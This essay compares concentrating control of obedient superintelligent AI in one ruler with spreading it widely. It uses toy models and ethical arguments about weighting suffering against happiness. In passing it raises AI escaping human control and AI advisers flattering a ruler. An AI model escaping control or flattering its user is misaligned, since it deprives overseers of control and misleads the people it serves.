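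Herd doesn't think the risks are negligible, because competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* likewise warns that someone who decided to take over would probably be less moral than average. Even a decent ruler could make an enormous moral mistake, such as failing to see that some AI systems can suffer, and never correct it. A footnote also weakens one of the essay's main steps. Leaders attract flatterers, double down on bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful questions, and Herd thinks these tendencies will lead them to tell their AI to flatter them after all.

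Herd thinks a small, cooperative group would probably be safer than a single ruler, because averaging its members' wishes would remove most of the risk from one horrible member. That depends on how the wishes are averaged. If each member controls an equal share, the group is no better in expectation than one member picked at random. It is safer if the others can outvote a sadist. He would like it even more if the group took its direction from the public.

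He thinks it would be best not to build such AI until people understand it better and have better plans. He defends concentrated control as the least bad of the options that seem likely, partly because he expects widely shared AI of this power to be unstable. He also argues that more developers would mean more chances for AI to escape human control altogether. He says that without this risk he would be undecided between concentrating power and spreading it. So if we assume that AI reliably obeys whoever controls it, even the main advocate of a single ruler doesn't clearly favour one.

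### Two readings of the same history

Herd developed the argument in a written debate with cousin_it, a pseudonymous writer. They exchanged private drafts for about a month, each strengthening his statement in response to the other's, and stopped after roughly ten rounds without agreeing.

In his opening essay, cousin_it argues that, historically, the more absolute and less accountable a ruler's power was, the worse the subjects usually fared. He notes that Leopold was good to the Belgians while being horrible to the Congolese, and concludes that the difference in power mattered most, since the man was the same. People might not be safe even if AI removed a ruler's need to exploit them, since the early United States didn't need the labour of Native Americans, and that went badly for them. A ruler rich enough to spare something for favourite creatures could design new favourites and discard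 us. And a ruler who sincerely wanted to do good might follow an ideology that led to conversion therapy for gay people or a programme to create a New Soviet Man.

Herd thinks greed explains both historical cases, because Leopold wanted rubber and the settlers wanted land. Greed and unchecked power are hard to separate as explanations, since in each case the powerful were unchecked and had something to gain. A proper test would need someone with total power over people who had nothing worth taking, and no ruler has been in that position.

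One commenter thought Herd's defence amounted to saying that the real dictatorship has never been tried. The commenter saw ordinary evil as a willingness to do others great harm for a small gain, so it was little comfort that past rulers had motives besides sadism. Herd answered that even the powerful usually have more empathy than sadism, and that profit stops being a motive for harm when one AI can outproduce everyone. The argument about profit works for rubber and land, but less well for sex, deference or victory, which a ruler can only get from other people. Herd thinks that a ruler who wasn't very sadistic would prefer partners who liked and respected them. That seems right about most people, but it depends on the ruler's preferences, which abundance alone doesn't guarantee.

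Habryka (2026) independently makes a similar case in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, here means roughly what someone would want if they knew every fact they cared to know, were much wiser and no longer had to fight for power. Habryka argues that an autocrat has to buy off cronies and crush rivals to survive, whatever he would prefer to do. Reaching the top also takes great competence, so the people who get there may be only moderately worse than average.

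Some replies to Habryka suggest that, over decades, ruthlessness that began as a means of survival may become something the ruler values. Another commenter pointed out that Stalin and the Kims became more brutal as the checks on them disappeared, which is the opposite of what we would expect if security made rulers kinder. Herd could still be right if these men never felt safe, which may well be true. But then no historical dictator can be evidence for or against the theory.

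### Would the ruler become a better person?

A secure ruler might have fewer reasons to be decent as well as fewer reasons to be cruel. According to *AI centralization and the one ring*, human society works as well as it does partly because people of broadly similar power depend on and influence one another, which steers them towards the common good. Concentrated power could remove that pressure. Herd partly addresses this in his answer to a different objection. Asked whether a dictator would still worry about other people's opinions, he said yes, and that the most straightforward way to win people over is to give them what they want. He also admitted that the AI could simply make everyone adore the ruler.

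The most detailed criticism in the debate's comments is that comfort could stall a ruler's moral progress, which often comes from hard work and unpleasant experiences that people didn't choose. Comfortable people tend to distract themselves, and a superintelligence could supply distractions indefinitely. The critic imagined a three-year-old ruler who gets every wish and who faces challenges, or even matures intellectually, only on request. We wouldn't expect this child to become a wise adult, and the critic thinks it is similarly unclear where an adult with unlimited power would end up.

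More time does not necessarily help either. The critic reads Herd as assuming a small chance each day that the ruler asks for help in becoming wiser. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the ruler will almost certainly ask within a few centuries. But suppose there is also a 3 in 10,000 chance each day that the ruler makes a request that permanently changes their mind for the worse. The bad request then comes first three times out of four, even if the ruler lives for ever. Herd's optimism is therefore justified only if good changes are more likely than irreversible bad ones.

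The critic also worries that the ruler's values might depend mostly on who built their AI adviser. An AI that keeps pointing out contradictions might nudge a ruler towards the consistent, fairly impartial ethics that Herd expects, but it could just as truthfully tell the ruler that they would be happier as a Confucian, a Christian or a Scientologist.

Cousin_it doubts that a ruler would accept a frank adviser, because rulers have always wanted yes-men. He mentions the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI place no restrictions on it. Tetraspace, in *Alignment to Evil* (2026), considers the counterargument that an authoritarian who fires everyone who brings bad news will probably fail to make a superintelligence obey, since this is a precise technical problem. That could keep some of the rulers least willing to listen from controlling one. But a ruler can accept the truth about technology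 and still refuse to hear it about themselves. Stalin backed the crank biologist Lysenko over real geneticists, yet he also employed competent physicists and got his atomic bomb.

In reply to the points about comfort, the child and the adviser, Herd agreed that moral growth isn't guaranteed but said that a good outcome doesn't require it. He said the ruler only has to tell the AI to make life better for people, in as much or as little detail as the ruler likes. This seems a good answer to the worry about comfort, since even a spoiled child might ask for everyone to be happy. It is a weaker answer to the worry about the adviser, because the less detail the ruler gives, the more the AI has to decide for itself what a better life is.

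Herd defended the stronger claim, that rulers improve over time, in the discussion under Tetraspace's essay. His opponent doubted that a dictator would stay psychologically human for long. The ruler might merge with the AI, or remove the human tendency to change one's values in response to an argument. The ruler might also come to care less about others, for instance by growing callous from treating people as dolls. The opponent expected the process to be chaotic and thought few of its possible endpoints would be acceptable.

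Herd answered that if radical changes to the mind disrupt whatever makes people kinder, they should also disrupt whatever makes them crueller. But that doesn't help much if most of the ways a mind could change are bad. His better answer was that a fairly good ruler would take care not to turn into someone their present self would find horrifying. The opponent accepted this for a ruler who already made human flourishing a high priority and was competent enough not to bungle it. They disagreed mainly about rulers who start out as tyrants, and a tyrant who takes the same precautions against change will stay cruel.

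### Outsiders and enemies

Herd counts a person as basically good if their goodwill outweighs their ill will. Someone in the same discussion thought this missed the point, because people can be loving towards insiders and vicious towards outsiders without feeling any conflict. The outcome then depends on whom the ruler counts as an insider. A ruler who controls social pressure won't be pushed by it to include more people, and an authoritarian is likely to have many enemies, who are the hardest people to include. The argument that a ruler with only a tiny interest in others' welfare could still produce vast amounts of it also applies to a tiny interest in their suffering.

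Tetraspace was startled that a tenth of people say they want to create a hell with eternal suffering. The figure may not mean much, since a commenter noted that it was the same in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and suspected that respondents were messing with the researchers. Herd agreed that a ruler with a narrow circle of concern would be terrible in the short term. He hoped that aeons of argument with the AI would widen that circle, but was "very far from sure" which kinds of people would change.

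Habryka argues that even lasting hatred wouldn't use up much of the universe. A ruler who hates Bob could have him and thousands of other enemies tortured forever on the old Earth while trillions of people flourish elsewhere. To do harm on the scale of that flourishing, the ruler would have to create new victims, such as trillions of copies of Bob. Habryka thinks very few people would want this on reflection, and is at least 90 percent confident that Putin wouldn't.

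Many readers disagreed. One described a compulsive hatred in which the ruler already has Bob in as much pain as possible, is furious that he isn't in more, and gets a moment's relief only by making another Bob. Others worried less about revenge than about people who enjoy cruelty for its own sake. Some people post flashing images on epilepsy forums because they find it funny, and it isn't obvious that they would stop at a few thousand victims. Habryka accepts that an active taste for torture would be a much harder case, but considers it extremely rare and gives Putin about a 3 percent chance of having it.

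The assumption that kindness scales while cruelty doesn't is also questionable. Thane Ruthenis, who rates a future under Putin as worse than extinction, suggested that a selfish ruler might not want a vast civilisation of any kind. Such a ruler might keep a small court that lives and dies at their whim and put most of the universe into storage to prolong their own life. That would limit both cruelty and happiness. Habryka replied that most people want children, and want their children to have children, which would eventually fill the universe.

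Religious and political fanatics may be the least likely to change. *David Althaus's Shortform* finds it plausible that some would see giving up their beliefs as the greatest possible evil, and would use AI to make the world fit those beliefs. It adds that this possibility matters much more to people focused on preventing extreme suffering than to people focused on achieving a wonderful future.

### Accepting the argument and still rejecting the ruler

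Suppose Herd is right about all of this. Suppose also that good rulers use four-fifths of their resources to create happiness and keep the rest for themselves, while horrible rulers use everything to create suffering. Distributed control still produces 0.40 units of happiness and 0.005 of suffering, in the units of the earlier worked example. The middle column shows the break-even weights on suffering across Herd's range, and the right column shows what they would be if distributed control produced no happiness.

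| Chance of a horrible ruler | w* | w* if distributed control produces no happiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78 | 158 |
| 5.5% | 7.1 | 15 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 7.6 |

At the midpoint of the range, the happiness gap is 0.356, much larger than the 0.20 in the earlier example. Someone with a suffering weight of 10 should still reject the ruler, even though the ruler would have a 94.5 percent chance of being good. If the chance of a horrible ruler is 10 percent, a weight of 4 is enough. Reversing the verdict takes a very high weight only near the optimistic end of Herd's range.

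The large happiness gap also depends on good rulers doing much more than keeping their subjects comfortable. If they spent only a hundredth of their resources on making lives go well, expected happiness would fall below 0.01. Everyone alive might still be richer than any king in history, but distributed control would be better at every weight on suffering, as long as it kept producing expected happiness of 0.40. So the case for a single ruler requires more than slight goodwill. The ruler must also either want very little for themselves, as Herd suggests when he asks how many galaxies one person can enjoy, or grow more ambitious for others over time.

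The figures for suffering are again based on the assumption that cruel people use everything they control to hurt others, and Habryka's claim about Bob affects the result mainly by challenging this assumption. If the claim is true, w* is far higher and people with fairly high suffering weights can accept the ruler, though rare exceptions could still dominate the estimate.

Some people would refuse whatever the weight on suffering. One of Habryka's critics would rather have no future than a new paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as physically possible. Habryka asked another critic to imagine an excellent life with a tenth of a second of torture every ten thousand years, and thought that rejecting such a life would be confused. The critic replied that the comparison assumes endless torture is no worse than many very short tortures added together, when it might be much worse.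 This critic also thought that even if Habryka were right about most of the factual questions, the two of them would probably still disagree about whether such a future was worth having.

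## The case for shared control when suffering gets no extra weight

In most of the examples so far, a single ruler produced more happiness than a crowd of power-holders, and the question was how much extra suffering that happiness could justify. But the crowd might produce more happiness than the ruler. If it does, and causes no more suffering, shared control is better at every suffering weight, so even someone who holds the symmetric view (w = 1) should oppose the ruler.

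William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the main argument for shared control when suffering gets no extra weight in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They think the most likely route to a very good future is that some people, perhaps very few, end up with good values and get most of what they want by trading with everyone else. If enough people share control, it may be enough for one of them to develop those values, whereas a single ruler would have to develop them personally.

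### Why a few people may be enough

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that very good futures are a narrow target. Even if everyone agreed to fill the galaxies with happy lives, they would still have to choose which minds and experiences to create, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think the vast majority of experiences yield less than half as much value per unit of resources as the best ones. A civilisation could therefore make everybody rich and content and still miss most of the happiness it could have had. It is unlikely to reach a very good future unless someone deliberately aims for one.

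They don't expect most people to do so, but they think a minority might be enough, even one person in a million (about 8,000 people today). For example, most people might want a comfortable utopia in the Milky Way and care little about what happens elsewhere, while a small group wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. The small group could give up its claims to the Milky Way in return for all the other galaxies, and both sides would get almost everything they wanted. Superintelligent AI could help by finding such deals and enforcing contracts between people who don't trust each other.

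This kind of trade makes equal shares better than a lottery for total power, when the two would otherwise tie. If one person in a hundred has good values, equal shares give such people only 1 percent of the power, but they might be able to trade that for most of the universe, because hardly anyone else wants the distant parts.

Groups gain much less from trade when each wants as much as possible of its own thing. Two people who value worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist, because nobody can worship both gods at once. A majority could also ban whatever a minority values most, and groups could threaten one another. With these problems in mind, Will MacAskill guesses that the future, if humanity survives, will achieve 5 to 10 percent of the best possible value on average, up from his earlier guess of less than 1 percent.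 The new guess leaves out the risk of vast suffering, which he calls "a big caveat".

### A model with three kinds of people

In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought quantifies the argument with a toy model that MacAskill devised. The model has three kinds of power-holder. Bodhisattvas want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings. Rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or untouched wilderness. Easygoers, the great majority, want a pleasant utopia in the Milky Way and don't much care about the rest of the universe.

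The power-holders then auction off space. Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours, but distant galaxies stay cheap, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide them. Since nearly all galaxies are distant, the value of the future on a scale from 0 to 1 is the bodhisattvas' share, B/(B + R), where B is the number of bodhisattvas and R the number of equally rich rivals. If there are no bodhisattvas or rivals, the distant galaxies stay empty and the value is zero.

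Let p be the chance that any given power-holder is a bodhisattva, and q the chance that they are a rival. With N power-holders, the chance that all of them are easygoers is (1 − p − q)^N. Otherwise at least one person wants the distant galaxies. Each such person is a bodhisattva with probability p/(p + q), so this is also the share that bodhisattvas can expect to get. The expected value of the future is therefore:

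p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

If 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and 1 in 10,000 is a rival, this gives:

| Power-holders | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 |

A single ruler chosen at random is almost certainly an easygoer, who would leave the distant galaxies unused. If 10,000 people share control, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one of them wants those galaxies. Beyond 100,000 people, the expected value stays at 0.5 because the number of rivals grows as fast as the number of bodhisattvas.

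Nobody knows what p is. Forethought multiplies three guesses: 0.1 to 50 percent of people are committed enough to doing good, 10 to 50 percent of those would reflect in the right way, and 1 to 100 percent of those would start from the right intuitions. The product ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 4. For any given p and q, the value climbs steeply until N is around 1/(p + q) and then levels off. Because we don't know where the steep part is, each tenfold increase in N has a similar chance of crossing it. If rivals are roughly as rare as bodhisattvas, Forethought therefore expects each tenfold increase to add about the same amount of value, up to somewhere between 100,000 and a million people.

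That condition may well fail. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many more people to want ever more resources once they are rich enough to satisfy their other wants. They guess that altruists are only about ten times as common among people with such open-ended wants as in the whole population, which implies that roughly one person in ten has such wants. If 1 in 10,000 people is a bodhisattva and about 1 in 10 is a rival for the distant galaxies, bodhisattvas end up with a thousandth of those galaxies, however many people share power. Sharing power is still ten times better than a random ruler, but the value of either is close to zero.

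The value for a single ruler also depends on what an easygoing ruler does with galaxies they don't want. In the model, the ruler leaves them empty. An easygoer who shares power can sell unwanted galaxies for something closer to home, whereas a ruler who already owns everything has no reason to sell. But a ruler with a little goodwill, of the kind Herd attributes to nearly everyone, might let anybody settle the distant galaxies. If half of all easygoing rulers did this, and the settlers were a large and fairly typical sample of humanity, the expected value under one ruler would rise from 0.0001 to about 0.25. That is half of what a large crowd achieves, and it requires no moral insight from the ruler.

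In the model, the rivals' galaxies also have no value, even if they are full of happy copies of one person. Forethought justifies this by assuming that the most flourishing minds are worth far more than ordinary human ones. Counting the copies' happiness would raise the values for one ruler and for a crowd by the same factor.

### Goods that everyone wants a little

If rivals are common, the argument for sharing power has to rely on moral public goods, which many people want to exist for moral reasons but few would pay for alone. The million people who agreed to create flourishing strangers instead of copies of themselves were funding one. Suppose each person gets 1 unit of satisfaction from each unit they spend on a private project, and m units from each unit that anybody spends on the shared good. Person i's satisfaction is:

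u_i = x_i + m × y

Here x_i is the person's private spending and y is everyone's total spending on the shared good. Someone who acts alone in moving one unit to the shared good loses 1 and gains only m. If N people agree to move one unit each, each loses 1 and gains N × m, so the deal is worth making when N is at least 1/m. People who care a thousandth as much about the shared good as about their own projects need at least a thousand participants to make the deal worthwhile.

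Forethought guesses that m is between 1 in a million and 1, with every order of magnitude equally likely. On that assumption, 1,000 power-holders have a 50 percent chance of being enough, and a million are certain to be enough.

An example in Forethought's longer essay on moral public goods shows how large the effect could be. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them. They want basic comforts, which matter less the more they have, and copies of themselves, which they value equally however many they have. They also want flourishing civilisations, but value a dollar spent on those only a five-billionth as much as a dollar spent on copies. A dictator with these tastes spends $400 on comforts and everything else on copies. If everyone has an equal $10,000 but they can't coordinate, each person divides their money the same way. If they can coordinate, each dollar a person agrees to give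 brings ten billion dollars to flourishing civilisations, because everyone else gives a dollar too. Each person then spends $100 on comforts and $9,900 on flourishing civilisations, which get 99 percent of the world's wealth instead of nothing.

Sharing power achieves nothing in this example unless people can coordinate, and everyone would rather let others pay. Forethought's researchers hoped voluntary contracts would solve this problem but found it surprisingly hard to avoid. With advanced technology, people might even alter their minds to stop wanting the shared good, so they would have no reason to contribute. The researchers therefore favour spreading power widely under a government that can tax people for the shared goods they vote for.

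The result also depends on people's preferences. If everyone wants a fixed amount for themselves and spends the rest on shared goods, a dictator may fund more of those goods than a coordinated crowd would, because only one person's private wants have to be met first. If people give the same fraction of their wealth however much good it does, as many donors today seem to, neither sharing power nor coordinating makes any difference.

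A dictator might be able to make such deals even if nobody else on Earth held power. Some decision theorists think we should treat our own choices as evidence about what similar agents will choose in parts of reality we can never reach. A dictator who reasoned this way, and who thought there were enormous numbers of such agents, could fund a shared good expecting them to do the same. Forethought takes this possibility seriously. If it works, much of the advantage of having many power-holders on Earth disappears.

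Coordination can also fund terrible things. For example, many people might mildly want wrongdoers punished far too harshly. When wants are linear, people join whichever deal has the highest product of the number of participants and the value each places on the good. So if a tenth of the population values such punishment more than ten times as much as it values flourishing, that tenth will fund punishment instead. Forethought doubts that such harms would outweigh the benefits of coordination, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. That judgment is reasonable at w = 1 but less reassuring at w = 100.

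### Better arguments, and the danger of destroyers

The auction and the deals over shared goods take everyone's values as fixed, but power-holders might also improve each other's values. Equals can be blunt with each other, while a dictator's companions depend on the dictator for everything and have little reason to argue. Forethought thinks most of this benefit comes from increasing the number of power-holders from one to between ten and a few hundred, as long as they talk to one another and don't surround themselves with flatterers and sycophantic AIs.

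Larger groups are more likely to include someone who champions a rare but important moral idea. They are also more likely to include a "superreflector", who has AI make the best case for every known value system and then invent millions more. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people would do this, so a group of 10,000 probably already has one and would gain little by growing.

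Having more power-holders also raises the chance of including a destroyer, someone who would wreck the future for everyone, for example by setting off a physical process that destroys the universe. In the extended model, a single destroyer makes the value of the future zero. If 1 person in a million is a destroyer, and bodhisattvas and rivals are still 1 in 10,000 each, the expected value is 0.43 with 10,000 power-holders, peaks at 0.48 with about 27,000, falls to 0.18 with a million and is practically zero with ten million. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people are destroyers, which puts the best number of power-holders at about 10,000. But Forethought also thinks it rather unlikely that one person could do so much damage, since the others could demand verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system.

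Forethought estimates that the best number of power-holders is between 10,000 and a million. It warns that this estimate depends heavily on guesses about quantities nobody has measured, and assumes the power-holders differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do. The true optimum is probably higher, because the models leave out the unfairness of extreme concentration, the bad character of people who seize power, and the possibility that good things have diminishing returns.

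### Adding people who want suffering

The worst outcome in these models has zero value, because destroyers can empty the universe but nobody can fill it with suffering. Moorhouse explains in *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he and MacAskill set negative futures aside to keep their argument focused, not because they thought such futures very unlikely or not worth worrying about. The omission matters a great deal for a comparison that depends on suffering, because the auction that lets a rare saint buy distant galaxies cheaply also lets a rare sadist buy them.

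To see how much it matters, we can add a fourth kind of person to the original model. Tormentors, who make up a share t of the population, want to fill distant galaxies with suffering. Suppose they create as much suffering with each galaxy as a bodhisattva would create happiness. The expected value becomes:

(p − w × t)/(p + q + t) × [1 − (1 − p − q − t)^N]

The part in square brackets always grows as more people share power, so the sign of p − w × t determines whether sharing power is good or bad. Each additional power-holder increases expected value if w is below p/t and reduces it if w is above p/t. The number of rivals affects how much is at stake, but not whether sharing power raises or lowers expected value.

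If 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and 1 in 100,000 is a tormentor, the break-even weight is 10. A million power-holders would produce about 0.48 units of happiness and 0.048 of suffering. A randomly chosen ruler would most likely leave the universe empty, so the expected amount of each is almost zero. Both gaps are therefore negative, and someone who gives suffering a weight above 10 should prefer the random ruler.

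Power-holders may also restrain each other. If they prevent 90% of the cruelty tormentors intend, the break-even weight rises from 10 to 100. But if tormentors are ten times as common as bodhisattvas and nobody restrains them, the break-even weight falls to 0.1, and even someone who gives suffering no extra weight should oppose sharing power more widely.

The relevant tormentors are people who would use whole galaxies for cruelty, and they are surely much rarer than people with a nasty streak. Someone who wants only to hurt a few hundred enemies is an easygoer about distant galaxies. But bodhisattvas are also much rarer than people who are merely kind. The argument for sharing power at w = 1 therefore assumes that benevolence is more common than cruelty on a cosmic scale, at least after allowing for restraint. That seems likely, though nobody has good data on either.

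Real rulers aren't chosen at random. With a million power-holders and no restraint, about 4.8 percent of distant resources go to creating suffering. A single tormentor would use all of them that way, so a single ruler causes more expected suffering than the million only if the chance that the ruler is a tormentor exceeds 4.8 percent. If the million prevent nine-tenths of the cruelty, that threshold falls to about 0.5 percent. Herd's range for the chance of a truly horrible ruler is 1 to 10 percent, which includes 4.8 percent and is entirely above 0.5 percent.

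Suppose that a single ruler would also produce almost no happiness, as in Forethought's model. Above the threshold, shared control is then better at every weight, but below it the single ruler is still better if the weight is high enough. For example, with a 1 percent chance of a tormentor and no restraint among the million, the single ruler is better at any weight above about 13.

### Would one ruler arrive at good values?

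Forethought's model gives a single random ruler a 1 in 10,000 chance of creating anything of much value. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd gives a single ruler a 90 to 99 percent chance of good to very good outcomes. The estimates differ partly because Herd asks whether most people would approve of the result, while Forethought compares it with the best possible future. As Moorhouse points out in the discussion thread, a future with only a tiny fraction of the best possible value could still be far better than today's world. Herd concedes that, compared with the best outcomes, it might be a moral tragedy if "only" a large portion of resources went to things everyone values. A future in which everyone alive is free, rich and happy but the rest of the universe is empty might satisfy Herd, but it would score almost nothing in Forethought's model.

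The scale matters because w* depends on total amounts of happiness. Suppose a kind but unadventurous ruler devotes four-fifths of all resources to happy human lives. The ruler achieves 0.4 of the maximum if the best possible minds would be twice as happy per unit of resources, but less than 0.001 if they would be a thousand times as happy.

People also disagree about where reflection leads. Herd calls the likely end point "roughly libertarian utilitarianism", which one critic in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one* found far too specific to be likely. A surprising number of people who read MacAskill and Moorhouse's drafts were similarly optimistic, and thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a mostly great future.

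MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is unlikely. People agree about a lot today, but mainly about things like health, wealth and freedom, which are useful for almost any goal. Once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly, that agreement could vanish. They compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

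Even a ruler who became a utilitarian might maximise the wrong thing. Two people who both want to maximise pleasure can disagree about what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. If there are no objective moral facts, MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason to expect different people to settle on the same answers. If there are such facts, they may be so alien that people wouldn't care about them after learning them, or would prefer not to learn them at all.

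Many people may not want to be guided at all by what they would conclude on reflection. For example, most people would still buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that years of earnest ethical thought would convince them to spend the money on someone else. Great wealth also doesn't reliably make people generous. Billionaires give away roughly 6 percent of the income their fortunes could be expected to earn, and a ruler might keep wanting more galaxies as collector's items.

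Even if reflection improves people, it should improve a crowd too. Suppose it turns 90% of people into bodhisattvas and 5% into rivals. The expected value is then 0.90 for a random ruler and 0.95 for a large crowd. If p is the share of bodhisattvas and q the share of rivals, a crowd in the original model always does at least as well as a random ruler, because p/(p + q) is at least p, so general optimism about human nature narrows the crowd's lead but doesn't reverse it.

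Concentrated control would come out ahead only if the ruler were more likely than other people to reach good values, or if the crowd wasted much of what it had. Herd believes both, because he thinks security improves people and that widely shared AI would be unstable. Forethought expects a lone ruler to reflect less well than people who have to deal with equals. Its model also leaves out most of the ways a crowd could waste resources.

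The midpoint of Herd's range is a 5.5 percent chance of a horrible ruler. If good rulers again spend four-fifths of their resources on happiness, one ruler produces 0.76 units of happiness and 0.055 of suffering, compared with 0.48 and 0.048 for the million power-holders. The break-even weight on suffering is then about 38, or 5.6 if the million prevent nine-tenths of the cruelty, so someone on the symmetric view should choose the ruler in both cases. But if we keep the 5.5 percent risk and use Forethought's estimate of the happiness a lone ruler would create, everyone should choose shared control, whatever weight they give to suffering.

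## How much extra weight suffering might deserve

A break-even weight of 8 should reassure someone who thinks happiness and suffering matter equally, but worry someone who thinks suffering matters a hundred times as much. Philosophers have defended both positions and several others. Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), sorts the views that favour suffering by strength. On the weakest, happiness can always make up for suffering, but each unit of suffering takes more than one unit of happiness to offset. On a lexical threshold view, no amount of happiness can make up for suffering beyond a certain point. Still stronger views give the slightest suffering priority over any amount of happiness, or give happiness no weight at all.

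Ord gives a good counterexample to these last views. Someone in a joyful utopia pricks a thumb on a rose thorn, and the scent of the rose more than makes up for it. If the slightest suffering takes priority, it would be right to prevent the prick by reducing everyone to a life of muzak and potatoes. Hardly anyone would accept that, so the serious disagreement is between equal weight, some finite extra weight and a threshold.

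### Equal weight

Ord's main argument for equal weight starts from the trades people make in their own lives, such as sprinting for a bus to get to the theatre on time. Suppose everybody wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, where a unit measures how much an experience adds to or takes from a person's wellbeing. Everyone would be better off. But if suffering counts three times as much as happiness (w = 3), the trade is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so someone who gives suffering that weight should stop people from making it. A similar trade exists for any weight above 1.

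Knutsson replies that the everyday examples prove little. A healthy person running for a bus probably isn't suffering, and if they are, the run may spare them a worse disappointment later. That may be right about buses, but it doesn't address Ord's trade, in which he stipulates that the suffering is real and the happiness is worth it.

A better reply uses a distinction that Knutsson draws elsewhere, between how bad suffering is for a person and how much that person's wellbeing matters to the world. Suffering can get extra weight in either judgment. Someone who adds it to the first might think that an hour of agony is ten times as bad for a person as an hour of equally intense bliss is good. They would never stop anyone from making a beneficial trade, because they already count the agony tenfold when working out whether the trade is beneficial. Ord's argument only works against people who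 add the weight when judging how much a person's wellbeing matters to the world.

This matters for the choice of ruler because the worked example measures happiness and suffering by the resources that produce them, not by their contribution to wellbeing. A person can accept everything Ord says about wellbeing and still give suffering a weight of 10 on the resource scale, if they think it takes ten galaxies of the best bliss to make up, in wellbeing, for one galaxy of the worst agony.

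Ord also suspects that extra weight is incoherent, because no natural unit puts happiness and suffering on the same scale. In a short video, Benthamite proposes that one unit of happiness be the happiest brain that some number of elementary particles could make, and one unit of suffering be the most miserable brain that the same number could make. This is close to the scale in the worked example, and it gives a clear meaning to the claim that one unit of suffering takes two units of happiness to outweigh. Knutsson adds that without a common scale, equal weight would face the same problem, since nobody could tell when amounts of happiness and suffering were equal.

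The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* responds to a further argument for equal weight, which applies to the far future in particular. The argument's first step, like Shulman's, is that future minds needn't copy the imbalance between pain and pleasure in animals. If so, the greatest pleasure that any mind could feel should match the greatest suffering in intensity, and better informed people would treat the two as equally important. The last step is shaky because people disagree about whether equal intensity means equal importance. But the argument should trouble anyone who gives suffering a high weight because they compare torture with the pleasures human brains can feel.

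### Extra weight, from a little to a lot

Ord writes that, to the best of his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism, the family of views that we should above all reduce suffering. Knutsson names several who have supported it or something close to it. For example, Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist call themselves members of the negative utilitarian family and say that unhappiness has greater weight than happiness.

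Probably the best argument for this milder view is a thought experiment by Jamie Mayerfeld, which Magnus Vinding (2020) quotes in *Suffering and happiness*. Surgeons give patients anaesthetics to spare them agony. Suppose a new drug gave people a joy as intense as that agony, with no drawbacks. Mayerfeld thinks providing this drug would clearly be less important than providing anaesthetics. If happiness mattered as much as equally intense suffering, providing the drug would be just as important.

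Mayerfeld's view about the drug is easy to agree with, but it is hard to be sure why. We can imagine surgery without an anaesthetic well enough to be horrified by it, but we may never have felt a joy of the same intensity. If so, we are comparing extreme suffering with moderate happiness, and the intuition is no evidence of how much extra weight suffering deserves.

Ord offers another explanation, that people want to help whoever is worse off. As a test, he asks whether you would rather spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Anyone who chooses the wretched person, or even hesitates, was at least partly moved by concern for the badly off. The test seems fair, and I suspect most people would hesitate. However, which explanation is right hardly matters for the choice between a ruler and a crowd. A cruel ruler's victims would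 be both suffering and the worst off, so someone who gives priority to the worst off will also demand a lot of happiness elsewhere to make up for what happens to them.

Thomas Hurka describes a more basic doubt, which underlies Knutsson's point that people's values may influence their estimates of how much suffering there is. Saying that a pain is more intense than a pleasure may just mean that the pain is worse than the pleasure is good. Suppose one person judges the despair of someone about to commit suicide to be equal in size to the joy of a researcher who has made the discovery of a lifetime. Another person says that only a far greater joy would match the despair, perhaps a heroin rush or something no human has ever felt. We treat the second person as having the higher w.

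None of these arguments establishes a specific weight. A modest weight for mild pain can become a very high one for extreme pain if the badness of pain grows faster than its intensity. If badness grows with the square of intensity while the goodness of happiness grows in proportion, pain at intensity 1 has a weight of 1 and pain at intensity 100 has a weight of 100. Someone could then give little extra weight to headaches and boredom and still think that almost nothing makes up for torture. The weight at the top of the scale would apply to the suffering a sadistic ruler inflicts.

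Ord points out that if suffering gets enough extra weight to make the average life worse than nothing, your mother's death would be wonderful for her, leaving aside the grief of others. The best healthcare system would also typically be the one that saved the fewest lives. Vinding answers that people can care about more than happiness and suffering, and that death also thwarts their projects and their wish to go on living. He adds that giving happiness and suffering equal weight would make it right to kill everyone in excruciating ways if enough sufficiently happy beings replaced them.

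Appealing to projects and autonomy is a reasonable way to avoid Ord's conclusion, but it changes the comparison between one ruler and many. Someone who values autonomy for its own sake can object even to a single ruler who never hurts anyone.

### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

Roger Crisp's *Pessimism about the Future* defends a threshold with the example of an hour of torture by electric shock. One survivor said it felt as if every bone in the body were breaking at once, and victims also suffer dread, humiliation and despair. Crisp claims only that it is as reasonable to believe that no amount of good could make up for such an hour as to believe that some amount could.

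Ord thinks any threshold above which happiness can't make up for suffering requires a very strange jump. Intensities of suffering can be lined up from extreme agony down to a pinprick, with each barely distinguishable from the next. If each is only finitely many times as bad as the one below it, then agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick. Some amount of happiness makes up for a pinprick, so a larger amount makes up for agony, unless happiness stops adding value at some point.

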